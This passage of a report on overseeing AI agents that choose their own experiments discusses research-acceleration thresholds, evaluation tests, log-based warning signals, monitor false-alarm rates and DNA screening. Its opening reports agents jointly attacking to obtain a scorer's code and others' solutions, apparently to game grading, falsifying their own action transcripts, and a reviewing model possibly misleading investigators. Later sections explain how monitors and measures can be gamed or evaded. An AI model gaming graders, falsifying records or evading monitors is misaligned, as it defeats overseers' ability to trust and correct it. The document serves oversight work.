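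The evidence for the main motive is far from conclusive. AI analysts labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. Of these agents, 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These categories can overlap, because an agent might want the records to see how earlier attempts were scored. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

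The agents' decisions to join weren't independent either. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. That would be very strong evidence of a shared aim if each had decided alone, but they were reading the same messages. Of the 100, 25 were at least partly following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help or empower other agents. Many may have picked up the aim from the board.

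Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. This helped a great deal, since an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer might both have downloaded the same private datasets. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, but there was far too much of it for three people to read. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

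Agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts of their actions, to see whether they could make it look as though they had done something else. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

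## How to measure the threshold and warn of it

Working out what one agent was trying to learn doesn't tell an overseer whether AI systems in general have become good enough at collecting data to need different rules. A rough definition, based on the argument for a threshold, is that a system has crossed it if it learns more from each experiment than expert researchers do, in fields it hadn't trained on, and if keeping its earlier results improves its later choices. The rules that companies and governments have written so far mostly measure how much AI speeds up AI research instead.

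### What existing rules measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could be dangerous, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it is easier to assess. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

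"Dramatically" means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, it would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on computing power.

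The first case includes choosing experiments, but only as one part of a research scientist's job. The second case doesn't depend on who chooses the experiments. Agents that wrote code very quickly but ran only the experiments people picked might double the rate of progress without collecting any data autonomously. Conversely, Quintin Pope's imaginary bioengineering system could outpace human biologists without making AI research any faster. Anthropic's test for automated research would miss a system like that, though the company tests separately for help with biological weapons.

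The policy's reporting rules are also relevant to self-directed data collection, because they require Anthropic's regular risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic writes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may make sense. A model's skill at choosing experiments could be one such threshold.

OpenAI and Google also consider AI research as a whole. In OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the highest level of "AI self-improvement" is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a single assessment of the risks of machine-learning research.

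The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists capabilities that developers should consider when they look for risks. The list includes automating AI research and adaptively learning new tasks, the second of which is closer to autonomous data collection. The code leaves companies to decide how much of either capability is too much.

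### What companies and evaluators found in 2026

Anthropic said in its public August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, an evaluation organisation that read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. When estimates are this uncertain, a company can report that it is below the threshold even though it is almost as likely to be above it.

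METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

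The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The gap between Anthropic's figure and this one may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

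Outsiders can't check much of the rest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

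In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra was responding partly to a securities filing in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

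METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, while Tadepalli calculates that it caused less than half. This disagreement may not matter for the threshold, because the policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and 40% might qualify.

The size of the speed-up also depends on what you measure. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers much more. Better algorithms are only part of progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour would need to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Her final guess is about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

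Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve, but this agreement is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

Google, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end, although it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

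Both statements could be true. If research gets harder every year, AI could do a growing share of it while the overall rate of progress stays the same. People would then choose fewer of the experiments, but a threshold based on the rate of progress would give no warning.

### A test with matched budgets

A more direct test would change only who or what picks the experiments. Suppose a random-number generator, a standard optimisation program, a team of human experts and the AI agent each choose up to 200 experiments to run on the same equipment. The testers give each set of results to a separate, identical copy of a model that had no part in choosing the experiments, then have each copy predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

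Using the same learner separates how well the agent chooses experiments from how efficiently it models the results. An agent that chose ordinary experiments but analysed them brilliantly would get no credit here for the analysis. To measure its analysis, testers could give the agent the randomly chosen data and see how much better its predictions were than the standard learner's.

The score is the number of experiments a chooser needs before its copy of the learner predicts accurately enough. These results are invented:

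| Who or what chose | Familiar field | Unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | 200 | 200 |
| Standard program | 80 | 80 |
| Human experts | 50 | 100 |
| AI agent | 40 | 95 |

Comparison with random choice shows how much choosing experiments well can help in a field. If no method needed fewer than 180 experiments, even a perfect chooser would gain little, as with the box of components that a tester can only check one at a time. In the familiar field above, the agent needs a fifth as many experiments as random choice and half as many as the standard program. The second comparison shows what the agent adds to software that any laboratory could already use.

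The comparison with experts shows whether people still choose better. In the familiar field they don't, though the agent's lead is small.

In the unfamiliar field, the agent still needs fewer than half as many experiments as random choice, but the standard program now beats it. The agent's earlier advantage must have come mostly from what it already knew about the familiar field. It beats the experts by five experiments, so it just meets the first part of the threshold's definition, but a lead that small could easily be chance. An agent that still needed only about 40 experiments in many different fields would be much stronger evidence.

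Testers will struggle to find a field that is unfamiliar to a model trained on most of the internet, but they could invent one, such as a simulated chemistry with altered rules. Generating new rules for every test would also stop developers from training models on the answers. But simulations are tidier than laboratories, where instruments drift and samples get contaminated, so at least one of the fields tested should involve physical experiments.

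The threshold also requires that learning accumulates. To check this, the testers could have two copies of the agent work through five invented fields in a row, letting one keep its notes and updated weights and resetting the other after each field. If the copy that keeps them needs 95 experiments in the first field and only 50 in the fifth, while the reset copy still needs about 95, the agent is getting better at experimenting in general.

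In one version of the test, the choosers should be free to combine the equipment in ways the testers haven't listed. The mathematics suggests that the largest possible gains would come from inventing new kinds of experiment, and a test with a fixed set of experiments would miss those gains.

A good test would be expensive, mostly because of the human experts it needs. With eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate for the best model's compute multiplier ranged from 1.15 to 4.37. If most of that uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, 32 tasks would narrow the range to about 1.6 to 3.2. Having two experts do each of the 32 tasks, at $9,123 per run, would cost about $584,000. An AI company could easily afford that, but most outside evaluators would find it difficult.

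The test would need frequent updates too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Signals in the experiment logs

Agents leave records every day, even though they are tested only occasionally. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training data that conflict with its published principles for Claude. Logs like these could also show how agents choose their experiments.

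**Gain per experiment** is the most direct signal. If agents had to record a prediction before every experiment, an overseer could measure how much their predictions improve per hundred experiments without understanding any one of them. A steady rise in that rate would be a warning that agents are choosing better experiments or learning more from each. The warning could come months before the improvement appeared in a finished model, because a company must first combine many results and train a new model. But the rate might also rise only because the agents have a better instrument or an easier problem. Early experiments usually teach more than later ones, so overseers should compare projects at the same stage.

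**A rising share of experiments begun without instruction** would be a sign that people are losing control over what their systems learn. The share could rise well before agents become better than people at choosing experiments, since a company may delegate the choice simply to save time. It could also rise because somebody changed a permission setting or because agents are running many trivial simulations. An overseer therefore also needs to know what share of the money goes to experiments that agents begin themselves. If an agent runs 90 simulations on its own initiative at $1 each, and ten training runs on instruction at $640 each, it has begun 90% of the experiments itself but spent only 1.4% of the money on them.

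**Movement into new domains** would be a warning sign that the ability is general. Pope expected a system to improve mostly in the fields where it had collected data, so an agent that kept moving into new fields and quickly became good at them would be evidence against his view. This could give months of warning in laboratory science, where a system that has just begun simple biology experiments still has many slow rounds ahead of it, but it might give only days in software. The innocent explanation is usually that a user asked for it or that the task crosses fields, as when an agent designing a battery has to learn some chemistry.

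**Experiments on the agent's own training or grading** could be a sign that it is trying to get better scores without doing better work, as many of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack apparently were. They could also be the start of a system deliberately improving itself. A software agent may need only hours to go from studying a grader to exploiting it, so there could be very little warning. But studying training and grading is ordinary work at an AI company. The signal would be more useful if it covered only the systems that train or grade that particular agent, and only experiments that its task doesn't require, though an agent running such experiments might still just be looking for a bug.

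**Requests for equipment or access** would be a sign that an agent is trying to expand the set of experiments it can run. They may be the most useful warning, because someone has to approve a purchase and the equipment may take weeks to arrive. Most requests will be innocent, like GPT-5's suggestions of reagents to Ginkgo's staff. The overseer may learn more from how an agent responds to a refusal than from the request. An agent that looks for another way to get the access is more worrying than one that finds another way to do its task.

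### Indicators outside the company

Only the company can see most of these logs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It proposes tracking general capabilities, benchmarks of AI research and signs of automation inside companies. It says that outsiders currently depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on these indicators.

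Toner and colleagues divide AI research into scientists' tasks, such as designing experiments and deciding which ideas to pursue, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code and watching for crashes. Companies could usefully report AI's share of each separately. If AI did 90% of the engineering and 10% of the science, people would still choose most of the experiments. But Toner and colleagues count collecting datasets as engineering, so in these reports an agent that decided what data to gather could look like one that only writes code.

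They also doubt that more data would settle the debate about how far automation will go, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks computing power is the main limit can see AI doing more and more of the coding and still expect progress to level off. The matched-budget test could narrow that disagreement a little by showing whether better choices let a company get the same results from less computing power.

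Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, worry that benchmarks may not reflect what happens inside companies. They propose tracking capital's share of research spending, among other measures. If a company spends increasingly more on chips and less on salaries, machines may be doing more of the research, although chips may also have become more expensive. They also want to know whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace.

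OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks several figures of this kind, including how researchers spend their time, how much they use agents and how many research experiments they run. The number of experiments measures only throughput. If a company runs three times as many experiments and progresses twice as fast, each experiment yields a third less progress. OpenAI also tracks an index of its models' capabilities, so it could report progress per experiment. That figure would be crude, because it would count a one-minute check and a week-long training run equally.

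### How much time a warning leaves

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to respond. Suppose a company sets an alarm at half the level of skill it considers dangerous, and its AI's skill doubles every three months. The company then has three months to act before the AI reaches the dangerous level. If it collects measurements monthly, up to a month may pass before anyone sees the alarm, and checking it takes another two weeks. That could leave as little as six weeks, which is too short if new safeguards take two months to install.

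An alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level would add three months of warning. It would also go off more often for systems that never get much better, and staff might learn to ignore it.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but a skill that doubles every three months will quadruple in six. The policy partly covers the gap by requiring an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, but this works only if someone notices the increase in risk.

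Anthropic's rule also helps because it lets the company count its threshold as crossed based on expected progress, without waiting for the acceleration to happen. But outsiders can't easily check a company's private forecast. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could predict slower progress, and nobody could prove it wrong until later.

Companies and agents can also game any of these measures. If a regulator limited the share of experiments begun without instruction, a company could have an employee approve 10,000 at a time without reading them. If it limited the number of experiments, researchers could count ten training runs as one experiment. Using a monitor's flags to train an agent is riskier still, because the agent may learn to avoid the flags instead of the behaviour. Overseers can reduce these problems by keeping some measures out of training and checking a random sample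 of experiments by hand. Agents may also behave differently when they know people are watching them.

### Finding 100 experiments in a million

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 experiments a month, and 100 of them would concern a well-informed overseer. A monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours a month, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people.

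If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless experiments, it would raise about 100 false flags, and about 47% of all flags would be right. One person could check all the flags in a week.

It is hard to show that a monitor is that good. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, the company would have to run it on about 30,000 experiments known to be harmless and get no false alarms. To measure how many bad experiments it catches, the company would have to plant some, and real ones may look different.

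Adding a second monitor is another way to reduce false alarms. If it also catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, and reviewers look only at experiments that both monitors flag, they will see 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two versions of the same language model would probably misjudge many of the same experiments, so the second would remove few of the false alarms.

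Counting flags by agent can help even more. Suppose 1,000 agents run 1,000 experiments each, and one agent is responsible for all 100 experiments of concern. Even with the poor monitor, an ordinary agent gets about 10 false flags and almost never more than 25, if false alarms occur at random. The agent of concern gets about 99. An overseer could find it immediately without reading a single experiment. (An agent that repairs grading software might get just as many flags for good reasons, but a person can check that quickly.)

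This doesn't work if the 100 experiments come from 100 different agents. Each would get about 11 flags instead of 10, and nobody could pick them out. A monitor that looks at one agent at a time could therefore miss a project that many agents share, so overseers should also group flags by goal, by dataset and by which agents exchange messages.

### Screening in biology

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because almost all their customers are harmless. Many of them compare each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and have a person review the worrying matches. They can do this before making anything.

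DNA screening has two advantages over monitoring experiments. A DNA order specifies the exact sequence the customer wants, and biologists already have lists of many dangerous sequences. Nobody has a similar list of dangerous experiments in AI research, where the same training run could be routine for one agent and worrying for another. DNA orders also go through a supplier that can refuse them, whereas an agent with its own computer can run a simulation without asking anyone.

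DNA screening has gaps. A customer can split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from several companies, none of which sees the whole. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners showed that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The developers updated the software, which then caught most but not all of the redesigned toxins. Screening lists also contain only dangers already recognised, so screening is weakest against new discoveries, which a good autonomous experimenter would produce.

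Cloud laboratories, which run experiments on robots for remote customers, can see more than a DNA supplier can. They receive the full instructions and produce the results, so they can follow how a customer's experiments change from round to round. Ginkgo's software confirmed that its robots could make each mixture for GPT-5, and a laboratory could add a safety check at that step. It would still see only the experiments an agent sent it. Laboratories would have to share records to notice an agent that split a project among them, and their customers would probably object.
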